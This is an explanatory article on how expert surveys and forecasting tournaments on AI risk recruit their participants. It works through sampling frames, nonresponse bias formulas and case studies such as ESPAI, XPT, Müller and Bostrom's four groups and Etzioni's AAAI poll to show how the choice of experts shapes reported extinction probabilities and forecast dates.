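# How surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI risk recruit their experts, and how this shapes their results

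## Why does it matter how the experts in an AI risk survey were found?

Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI risk ask people how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Nobody can measure that probability directly, so expert opinion is one of the few kinds of evidence available. In a survey, each person fills in a questionnaire alone, usually once. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on a set of questions, then debate and revise them, and the organisers pay for good performance. Both methods produce an estimate attributed to a group, such as "AI researchers give a 5% chance of extinction", and that estimate depends partly on how the organisers recruited the group.

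Two projects show the problem. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 with subject specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the results. The median AI expert in the XPT gave a 3% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median was 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes.

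Some of this spread comes from differences in the questions. AI Impacts told its participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. It then asked about the long run, with no end date, and gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. XPT participants had to allow for the chance that such machines never arrive, and only extinction before 2100 counted. So the difference between 3% and 5% can't be read as a difference between two kinds of expert.

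The gap within the XPT is harder to dismiss, because both groups answered the same question with the same deadline. The AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. An organiser who had invited only one group would have published only that group's figure, and could have called it "expert opinion" in either case.

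### Who is an expert on AI risk?

Each organiser of an AI risk survey has to decide who counts as an expert, because the field has no licence, no agreed qualification and no register like the medical one a survey of surgeons can start from. At least four groups could reasonably be counted as experts.

People who publish machine-learning papers know the technology and have watched it develop, but Grace and colleagues themselves caution that these people are experts in AI research and may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's future. Most have not studied the danger closely either. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Safety researchers, who work on how advanced AI could go wrong and how to prevent it, have done that thinking, but some presumably chose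 the field because they already judged the risk to be high. Social scientists have relevant expertise because a catastrophe would depend on firms, governments and armies as well as on software. Forecasters may know little about AI but have shown that they can put sensible probabilities on uncertain events.

Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes their record as one over "short time horizons", which in practice means up to about two years. It is an open question whether they are as skilled at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

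Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so experts cannot be chosen by how often they have been right about it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback". Questions that resolve sooner help a little. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's near-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. On AI, participants underestimated progress, superforecasters especially, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This counts against the superforecasters' judgment about AI, though underestimating test scores is quite different from underestimating the risk of extinction.

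The effective altruism (EA) movement further complicates the choice of experts. EA tries to do the most good with given resources, and part of the movement ranks extinction risk from AI as a top priority. Its members therefore include many people who have thought about the subject for years and are willing to spend their evenings on a tournament about it. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

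### The path from a population to an answer

The target population is the people whose views a study is meant to describe, such as all AI researchers. The sampling frame is the list from which the organisers invite people. For the 2023 ESPAI, that list consisted of people who had published in 2022 at any of six AI venues.

Coverage error arises when the list and the population do not match. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* gives several causes, including members of the population who are missing from the list and people on the list who are not in the population. A list of conference authors leaves out an engineer who builds large models but never publishes, and it may include a biologist who co-wrote a single paper. Both are errors if the target population is "AI researchers", but not if it is "people who published at these six venues", so coverage is hard to judge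 when the target is vague. More replies do not fix the problem, because people who are not on the list cannot reply.

The recruitment channel is the route by which a person comes to take part, such as a personal email, an open call, a mailing list or a colleague's referral. The XPT's organisers put out a web form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, where interested readers could leave an email address. An open call like this has no sampling frame, and neither does a network sample, which organisers recruit through their own contacts, programmes or community. In both cases nobody knows how many suitable people never heard of the study, or heard of it and chose not to take part.

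Where a list exists, the organisers can calculate a response rate, the share of validly invited people who answer. The rate depends on who counts as validly invited. AI Impacts received 2,778 responses in 2023 from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. Including the 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed would lower it to just under 14%.

Koch and Blohm (2016), in *Nonresponse Bias*, distinguish unit nonresponse, where a person gives no data at all, from item nonresponse, where a participant skips particular questions. In the 2023 ESPAI, on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so nearly all the nonresponse was unit nonresponse. AI Impacts also showed many questions only to a random subset of participants, which made the sample for each question smaller but did not bias it.

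### How nonresponse turns into bias

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who answer differ, on the question asked, from those who do not. For an average it follows from simple bookkeeping. If a share r of the invited people respond, the true mean of the whole group is r times the respondents' mean plus (1 − r) times the nonrespondents' mean. Subtract that from the respondents' mean, which is the figure the study publishes, and what remains is:

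bias = (1 − r) × (mean of respondents − mean of nonrespondents)

Organisers know r. They almost never know the second factor, since the missing people are missing.

The other form of the formula drops the idea that people come in two fixed types, responders and refusers. Each person instead has a response propensity, a probability of taking part, which can change with the topic, the length of the questionnaire or the payment on offer. Then, approximately:

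bias = covariance of response propensity and answer ÷ mean response propensity

The covariance measures how much people's propensity to respond and their answers vary together. If the two are unrelated, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however few people reply. Koch and Blohm describe two ways such a relationship can arise. The answer itself may affect participation, as when people who read poorly avoid a written literacy test. Or a third factor may affect both, as when interest in politics makes people more likely to vote and to take an election survey. Either could happen in a survey on AI risk. Fear of AI might prompt a researcher to open the invitation, or a long-standing fascination with the far future might make a researcher both more afraid of AI and more likely to open the invitation.

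An invented example shows why the response rate alone can't tell us whether a survey's average is close to the average of everyone invited. Suppose two surveys invite the same 1,000 researchers. Of these, 200 are worried and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 21%, while the other 800 put it at 1%, so the true mean is 5%. Survey A sends a dramatic invitation that mentions catastrophe, and many of the worried researchers respond. Survey B sends a dull invitation that most people in both groups ignore.

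| | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 60% | 15% |
| Worried researchers who answer | 180 of 200 | 33 of 200 |
| Other researchers who answer | 420 of 800 | 117 of 800 |
| Mean of respondents | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Mean of nonrespondents | 2.0% | 4.93% |
| Bias | 2.0 points | 0.4 points |

Survey A has four times the response rate of Survey B but five times the bias. The first formula gives a bias of 0.40 × (7.0 − 2.0) = 2.0 percentage points for Survey A and 0.85 × (5.4 − 4.93) = 0.4 for Survey B. The second formula gives the same results. In Survey A, a worried researcher has a 90% chance of answering and any other researcher has a 52.5% chance, so the covariance is 1.2 and the bias is 1.2 ÷ 0.60 = 2.0. In Survey B, the chances are 16.5% and about 14.6%, so the covariance is only 0.06 and the bias is 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 0.4.

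The low rate is still a weakness, because it allows the sample to be more skewed. Even if Survey A's 600 respondents had included all 200 worried researchers, the mean would have been about 7.7%, the highest possible. With 150 respondents, all of them could have been worried, and the mean would then have been 21%.

Missing responses can bias a survey, but a lower response rate doesn't always change the results. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate whose estimate of poor health was 19% lower than that of the census, which 96.5% of people answered. It also describes two surveys that used the Pew Research Center's questions and had response rates of 25% and 50%. Their results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons. The most worrying case for AI risk surveys is probably volunteering. People who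 do volunteer work answer surveys more readily than people who don't, even within demographic groups, so reweighting the sample by age or sex cannot remove the bias. If worry about AI has the same effect, matching respondents to nonrespondents on age, country and citation counts would miss it.

Researchers disagree about how much a high response rate should reassure readers. Groves and Peytcheva (2008) compiled 59 nonresponse studies and found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. Tourangeau (2021), in *Science and survey management*, describes a reanalysis of the same data that found a somewhat stronger relationship. Across individual estimates, the correlation between response rate and relative bias was only −0.19, but it reached about −0.4 when the researchers averaged the biases within each study and weighted the studies by their number of estimates. Differences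 between studies accounted for 21 to 40% of the variation in bias, so most of the variation was between questions in the same survey. A survey of AI researchers could therefore have little bias on when AI will fold laundry but a large bias on whether it will cause human extinction.

### Means, medians and who turns up

The formulas above apply to means and proportions. But most headline figures on AI risk are medians, the middle answer when all answers are ranked, and selection affects medians differently.

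In the invented example the true median is 1%, since 800 of the 1,000 researchers give that answer. Survey A's median is also 1%, because 420 of its 600 respondents say so, even though its mean is two points too high. Each extra worried respondent raises the mean, and more extreme answers raise it further, whereas the median stays at 1% until worried respondents make up half the sample. Past that point it rises to 21%. If the organisers had recruited through a network of safety enthusiasts and ended up with all 200 worried researchers and 150 of the rest, the mean would be about 12% and the median would be 21%.

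Survey answers bunch at round numbers, so the median can stay at one of them even when many answers change. Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the ESPAI, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. Opinion may have shifted in that year. AI Impacts also recruited from six venues instead of two, although the 2023 participants from the original two held very similar views to the full sample. A steady median is therefore weak evidence that a study has drawn the same sort of people each time, and if most of the people it recruits are worried, its median may be far from that of the field.

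## What did the early polls show about asking different groups of experts?

Most people who ran early polls on machine intelligence recruited their experts at meetings, where the list of attendees is a ready-made sampling frame. But people choose which meetings to attend, so the list is a poor match for a target population such as "AI researchers".

### Polls taken at meetings

Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, ran one of the first polls in 1972. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) traces it through archives to a ten-person conference on Lake Como that June. Michie handed out the questionnaire for the first day and again for the last, and it included a question on the risk of an eventual machine takeover. He had invited mostly friends and colleagues. Nine of the ten came from machine intelligence or related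 industries, and the tenth was a banker. William Olson, who ran the villa where they met, wrote that the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

Michie then put the questions to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". How Michie found the 67 is unclear. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee describe them in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) as the audience of a lecture series in London, while Powell says only that Michie distributed the survey to them. The response rate is also unknown because the accounts differ on whether 67 people received the form or filled it in.

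In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. The audience included all the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop, many other prominent researchers, graduate students with US military research funding, and a few theoreticians. They voted on multiple-choice questions during the conference. The organisers did not publish the votes, but Müller and Bostrom later obtained them and printed a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

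Three years later, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on building machines with broad, human-like abilities, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median participant gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to hold a conversation as a human would, and a 50% chance that by 2045 one would do research worthy of a Nobel prize. The Dartmouth question set a higher bar, but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People who think human-level AI is impossible also have little reason to attend a conference about building it.

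Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel called their 21 participants "leading specialists" in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a version for general readers. The group included six PhD students and a patent attorney, and all but four participants said they were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* also describes them as experts, but says they were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about when human-level AI would arrive. The participants reached no consensus on the risk of a bad outcome for humanity.

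*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%, at a conference run by Sandberg and Bostrom's own institute, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. The survey also compared philosophers, AI and robotics researchers, other computer scientists and everyone else, and found no significant differences in their views of the outcome. With 35 people, only a very large difference would have shown up. Choosing to attend may also have mattered more than academic field. In *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), wrote that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model", and that a small poll of a self-selected group proves little.

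### Müller and Bostrom ask four groups the same questions

Each of these polls covered one audience and used its own questions, so nobody could tell how much the audience mattered. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent one short questionnaire to four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most were theorists, and many were critical of large claims about progress in AI.
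- AGI: participants in two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on artificial general intelligence and one on its risks. Müller and Bostrom hosted the former and organised the latter.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

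Everyone received an email and up to two reminders. Members of the Greek association got these through its mailing list, and the others got personal links. The letter to the TOP100 group said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, and urged people to reply even if they thought the exercise was misguided.

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person would, a lower bar than the later ESPAI definition. They asked respondents by what year HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. They then asked them to assume HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

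| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability of "extremely bad" | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% | 2048 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% | 2040 |
| EETN | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% | 2050 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% | 2040 |

The two conference groups made up 36% of the invitations but 68% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom point out that these people knew who was writing to them, while most of the Greek researchers and the top-cited authors probably did not. So the overall figure of 18% comes mainly from people who had attended a conference that one or both of the authors had organised or hosted. (Anyone who belonged to two groups answered once and counted in both, so the number of separate people was somewhat below 170.)

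How much does this matter? The group means allow a rough test. Pooling all the replies gives each group a weight equal to its number of replies, and the average is then:

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 170 = 17%

Rounding in the group means can explain nearly all of the difference from the published 18%. The same sum with other weights gives other answers:

| Weighting | "Extremely bad" | "On balance bad" or "extremely bad" | Mean year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
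|---|---|---|---|
| By replies | 17% | 31% | 2081 |
| Four groups equally | 14% | 28% | 2084 |
| By invitations | 12% | 25% | 2087 |
| EETN and TOP100 only | 7% | 20% | 2084 |

Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome as "about one in three". Without the two conference groups, it would have been one in five, and the chance of an existential catastrophe would have fallen by more than half. The mean date would hardly have changed. Both columns contain means, so this contrast doesn't come from comparing a mean with a steadier median. The median date couldn't have changed much either, because a pooled median lies between the lowest and highest group medians, here 2040 and 2050, however the groups are weighted.

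None of these weightings is the right one, because the four groups together are not a sample of any population that anyone wanted to describe. Weighting by invitations gives nearly half the total weight to one Greek professional association, where 26 respondents represent 250 people invited. In the small groups, one answer can also shift the mean noticeably. If a single top-cited respondent had answered 100% instead of 0%, that group's mean would have risen by more than three percentage points.

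The other answers help explain why the risk figure depended so heavily on the group. The groups roughly agreed about when machines would match people at most jobs, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median AGI participant gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% for the median top-cited author. AGI participants also gave higher chances of both an "extremely good" outcome (28%, against 20% among the top-cited authors) and an "extremely bad" one (24%, against 8%). Enthusiasm for AGI can't be the whole explanation, because the PT-AI group gave a lower chance of an extremely good outcome than any other group, 17%, but a high chance of an extremely bad one.

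### Do forecast dates depend on the group too?

Later polls suggest that the predicted date depends more on who is recruited than Müller and Bostrom's data indicate. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) objected that only 29 of their 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while the largest group worked on AGI and might be predisposed to expect it soon. Walsh put the HLMI question to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and to 101 robotics experts. Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 and 2065, more than twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's overall median of 2040 and more than ten years later than that of their top-cited group. Walsh also polled 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, recruited through a link at the end. Their median was 2039, almost the same as that of Müller and Bostrom's experts.

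The format of the answers may account for some of the gap. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000 and left "never" out of their averages, though only seven respondents had ticked "never" for the 50% date, which is probably too few to matter much. Walsh offered eight options, including "after 2100" and "never", and interpolated between them. The time between the surveys doesn't explain the gap, since Walsh had thought that recent advances in deep learning might lead to earlier dates.

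Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a cleaner test in the summer of 2018. They gave the same forecasting questions to random attendees at two mainstream AI conferences and at a joint conference on human-level AI, which included that year's AGI meeting. They received 119 complete responses from the mainstream conferences and 45 from the other. People at the human-level AI conference expected machines to take over human tasks sooner, and were less uncertain about it. The difference was statistically significant for every forecast, in a model that also included job, region and gender. The choice of conference can therefore affect forecast dates as well as risk estimates. The close agreement among Müller and Bostrom's four groups may partly reflect which groups they chose and how few of the top-cited authors replied.

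### The people who would not answer

Reweighting the groups doesn't correct nonresponse bias within each one, and Müller and Bostrom worried about this bias. They suspected that people who found HLMI unlikely, or thought the whole idea confused, would be less willing to take part. For example, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," and called it a waste of time.

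One refusal shows that this kind of nonresponse happens, but not how common it is. To find out, Müller and Bostrom drew a random sample of 28 nonrespondents, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and sent them personal emails pressing them to answer. They left out the AGI group because it "appears already biased in the opposite direction", and the Greek association because they could not tell who had replied. Three of the 28 answered, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the PT-AI participant expected it later than the median but earlier than the mean. Müller and Bostrom reported no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected later dates, but warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

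Three people are too few to show that Dreyfus's view was rare among nonrespondents. If a share p of all nonrespondents agreed with him, the chance that three picked at random would include no one who did is (1 − p)³. That chance is 12.5% if half agreed, and it falls below 5% only when p exceeds 63%. The three were also not picked at random. They responded to a personal appeal, which someone who considered the questionnaire a waste of time would be especially likely to ignore.

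The follow-up also compared only the dates. Müller and Bostrom did not report the nonrespondents' mean for the risk question, where answers varied most between groups, so the bias formula can't be applied to that question.

### Etzioni's rebuttal and the reply

Press coverage tended to leave out the distinction between the four groups. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) reported a mean probability of 18% as a share of experts. The two are different, since the mean would be 18% if every respondent had said 18%, or if 18% of them had been certain of catastrophe and the rest had ruled it out. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) introduced a survey of "the world's top-cited living AI scientists", but its summary did not mention the conference groups that supplied most of the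 replies.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, thought that such coverage misrepresented the field and set out to ask a better group. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous poll in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, who were honoured for sustained contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. Eighty (41%) replied. The list of Fellows was a far better sampling frame for senior AI researchers than a list of people at an AGI conference, and the response rate was higher than Müller and Bostrom got from their top-cited authors.

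The poll's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Nobody chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He argued that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

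In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Someone can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still be very worried about it, as Russell was when he chose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Dafoe and Russell also pointed to Müller and Bostrom's top-cited group, more than half of whom had given at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. This group was a fair choice, and its answers were less alarming than those of the pooled sample. But "more than half" here means about 15 of the 100 people invited, and "on balance bad" covers much milder outcomes than extinction. In a published response, Etzioni maintained that the poll had contributed unique data and that the media had misrepresented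 Bostrom's work, but he did not address the missing question on risk.

Etzioni's poll can't show whether the Fellows held different views from Müller and Bostrom's respondents, because its answer options were too coarse. Most of the Fellows chose "more than 25 years", which in March 2016 meant after March 2041. A typical member of Müller and Bostrom's top-cited authors would have chosen the same answer, since that group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and expected superintelligence later still. A typical AGI participant probably would have too, since they expected HLMI around 2040 and gave only a 15% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. These two groups could therefore have given Etzioni the same most common answer, even though they differed threefold on the risk of catastrophe.

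The 25% of Fellows who said "never" are the most likely sign of a real difference between the groups. Only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. But 16.5% did so for a 90% chance, and Etzioni asked about something much harder to build than HLMI, which only has to do most jobs as well as a typical person. Walsh compared the Fellows' answers with the 90% dates and found them roughly similar. Someone would have had to ask the Fellows Müller and Bostrom's questions, including the one on risk, to separate the effect of who was asked from the effect of the wording.

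AI Impacts instead recruited from lists of conference authors for the first ESPAI, in 2016. The blog Slate Star Codex welcomed the change because the new survey, unlike Bostrom's, "didn't oversample experts at weird futurist conferences".

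## Whom does a list of conference authors include and leave out?

The ESPAI's organisers choose a set of machine-learning venues, collect the names of everyone who published there in the previous year, and email everyone whose address they can find. Invitations don't depend on knowing the organisers or attending their events, so the ESPAI avoids the main weakness of Müller and Bostrom's conference groups. But people who published only in other venues or years, or not at all, cannot take part.

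### How the organisers build the list

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 round, which went to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21.5%) replied.

For the 2022 survey, the organisers used the same two conferences but wrote to only a random half of the 2021 authors, because they were sharing the addresses with another survey. They received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%.

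The 2023 list was much longer. Grace and colleagues added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), which brought in people from a wider range of AI specialties. They started with about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022. They searched for email addresses in those papers, in other AI papers and elsewhere, and found 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 3,270 people opened the survey, 2,778 of them answered at least one question, and 95% of those who answered reached the end.

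The response rate depends on which of these totals goes in the denominator:

| Denominator | People | Share who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the papers | about 21,800 | 12.7% |
| Addresses found | 20,066 | 13.8% |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 15.0% |

The response rate is usually given as 15.0%, but the 12.7% figure is also useful because it includes authors who had no working address. There were about 3,300 of them, which is 15% of the names on the list and more than the number of people who answered the survey. Many had presumably changed university or moved to a company since their paper came out. Whether their views differ from everyone else's is unknown.

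### Who is on the list

Each author counts once, regardless of how many papers they wrote or where their name appears in the author order, so the list includes many junior people. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 participants had worked in their area for a median of five years, which means about half had entered it since 2018, after the first ESPAI. Each round therefore surveys a partly new population, even when the venues stay the same. In 2016, nonrespondents had spent an average of 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6 for respondents, so people on the list are probably a little more senior on average than the participants.

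A list of veterans would probably have lowered the headline figure somewhat. Grace and colleagues broke down the 2023 results by seniority. Overall, 57.8% of participants gave at least a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI. The share was 56.3% among people with more than 10,000 citations, 54.7% among those who had started a PhD by 2003, and still 48.0% among those with at least 20 years in their field. Since fewer than half of this last group answered 5% or more, their median must be below 5%.

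The list is also mostly academic. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both. Most of the highly cited respondents were machine-learning researchers, but others came from statistics, theoretical computer science and neuroscience.

Participants' answers differ more by the region where they studied than by seniority. In 2023 the median probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 10% among participants who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who studied in North America or Europe. The Asian-educated participants also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2016, participants who studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who studied in North America expected it in 74.

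Because of these gaps, the regional make-up of a list can affect a survey's results. Grace and colleagues could match region to an HLMI forecast for 1,609 people in 2023, and 39% of them had studied in Asia. Raising that share by ten points would make an average date about one year earlier (0.10 × 11 years), which is small compared with the disagreement between individuals.

The gap on extinction needs more caution, because when the same survey asked for the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example, the median was 5% in every region. Answers bunch at 5% and 10%, so a fairly small difference between two groups can double the median. Where someone took their first degree is also only a rough guide to where they come from, and a poor guide to where they work now. Many of the Asian-educated respondents in 2016 were studying or working outside Asia.

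### What changed when the list grew from two venues to six

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the year by which participants gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. The organisers had also added four venues, so they needed to know whether researchers had changed their minds or the survey had reached different researchers.

Grace and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Their HLMI date differed by about three months, so the new venues can't explain a 13-year shift. Of the 38 forecasts compared, 35 differed by less than seven months. The exceptions were the automation of all human occupations (6.3 years), beating professional testers at every Atari game (4.5 years) and phone banking (1.3 years).

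The true differences may be larger than these figures. The paper's text compares the NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full sample, whereas the heading of its table describes a comparison between the old and new venues. If the text is right, the figures understate the gap, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors themselves make up 58% of the full sample. For a simple average:

full sample = 0.58 × old venues + 0.42 × new venues

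old venues − full sample = 0.42 × (old venues − new venues)

Dividing the reported differences by 0.42 gives a gap between old and new venues of about 0.6 years for HLMI and 15 years for the automation of all occupations. These figures are approximate because the survey's dates are not simple averages. The conclusion about HLMI still holds, but the one about full automation is weaker, although 15 years is a less striking gap for an event that the participants placed 93 years away.

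All 38 forecasts are about dates, and the published comparison has no equivalent figure for the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Müller and Bostrom's four groups showed that agreement on dates is weak evidence of agreement on risk. The organisers of the 2016 ESPAI found their HLMI date close to those of Walsh's AI and robotics experts, but wrote that groups of experts might still differ on other topics.

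A close match on risk would also have had limited meaning, because all six venues publish technical AI research and many people publish at more than one. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 529 had papers at both an old venue and a new one. Comparing these venues shows how much opinion varies among people who publish technical AI papers, but not what anyone else thinks.

### A different answer from nearly the same list

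If the list determined the result, two surveys of the same conferences should give roughly the same number. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) provides a test. In 2019 the researchers contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 replied. They reused the ESPAI's question about the long-run impact of HLMI, including its five outcomes and its example of an "extremely bad" one, extinction. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

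| Survey | Authors contacted | Replies | Median, "extremely bad" | Mean, "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 5% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 2% | 7% |
| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 5% | 14% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 5% | 9% |

(The 2022 total of authors contacted follows from the 738 replies and the 17% response rate.)

The definition of HLMI may explain part of the difference. Most of the 2019 participants read about "human-level" machine intelligence, defined as machines collectively doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a lower bar than the ESPAI's "every task", and less capable machines might seem less dangerous.

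Zhang and colleagues could check this because they had also written again to all 352 respondents from 2016 and shown them the old definition. They scored each person's answers from −2 for "extremely bad" to +2 for "extremely good", weighted by probability, and found no significant difference between the two groups. But the definition could still matter, because only 84 of the 2016 respondents replied, and two groups can have similar overall scores while giving different probabilities for the worst outcome.

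Incomplete answers are another possible cause. Only 373 people across both groups answered the question about long-run impact. A technical error had left some questions out of part of the first mailing, and the organisers sent a corrected version in March 2020. In the 2023 ESPAI, by contrast, participants couldn't continue without answering the long-run impact question.

Opinion may also have changed between surveys. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people who had forecast HLMI in both 2016 and 2019. The group's combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for this shift to be statistically significant, but it shows that a combined forecast can move by 14 years even when the respondents are the same.

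The mean was 7% in the 2019 survey, 14% in the 2022 ESPAI and 9% in the 2023 ESPAI, so the 2023 mean was closer to the 2019 survey's than to the previous ESPAI's. Surveys of authors at these conferences have produced means up to seven points apart and medians up to three points apart, a wider gap than the one between the XPT's AI experts and the ESPAI's participants.

### A target population without an invitation list

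Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, also defined their experts by publications, but recruited them quite differently. In May and June 2022 they ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. They counted 6,323 such people in the ACL's records.

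They did not write to all 6,323. Instead they set up a website and advertised it through many channels:

- an email to the ACL's membership list
- flyers, posters and free stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin
- Twitter, where users retweeted the original announcement more than 100 times
- Slack channels, including one with over 470 NLP researchers
- personal emails to 568 senior authors with at least eight qualifying papers
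- WeChat, to encourage researchers in China, and word of mouth

They also promised to donate $10 to a charity of each participant's choice. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 reported enough papers to belong to the target population, and the published results cover only this group.

The survey got answers from about 5% of its target population. Its response rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 6,323 saw an advertisement. The publication rule kept unqualified people out of the results, but it didn't make the qualified people who answered any more typical of those who didn't.

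When asked how they had heard of the survey, 37% of participants said Twitter, 21% the ACL email, 19% another mailing list or messaging forum, 15% word of mouth or personal contact, and 3% the stickers and flyers. People in the United States made up 58% of participants but only 35% of ACL members, while people in the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of participants and 26% of members. The gap is large, though ACL membership is not quite the same as the target population. Michael and colleagues suspect that it arose mainly from recruiting through Twitter and their own personal networks.

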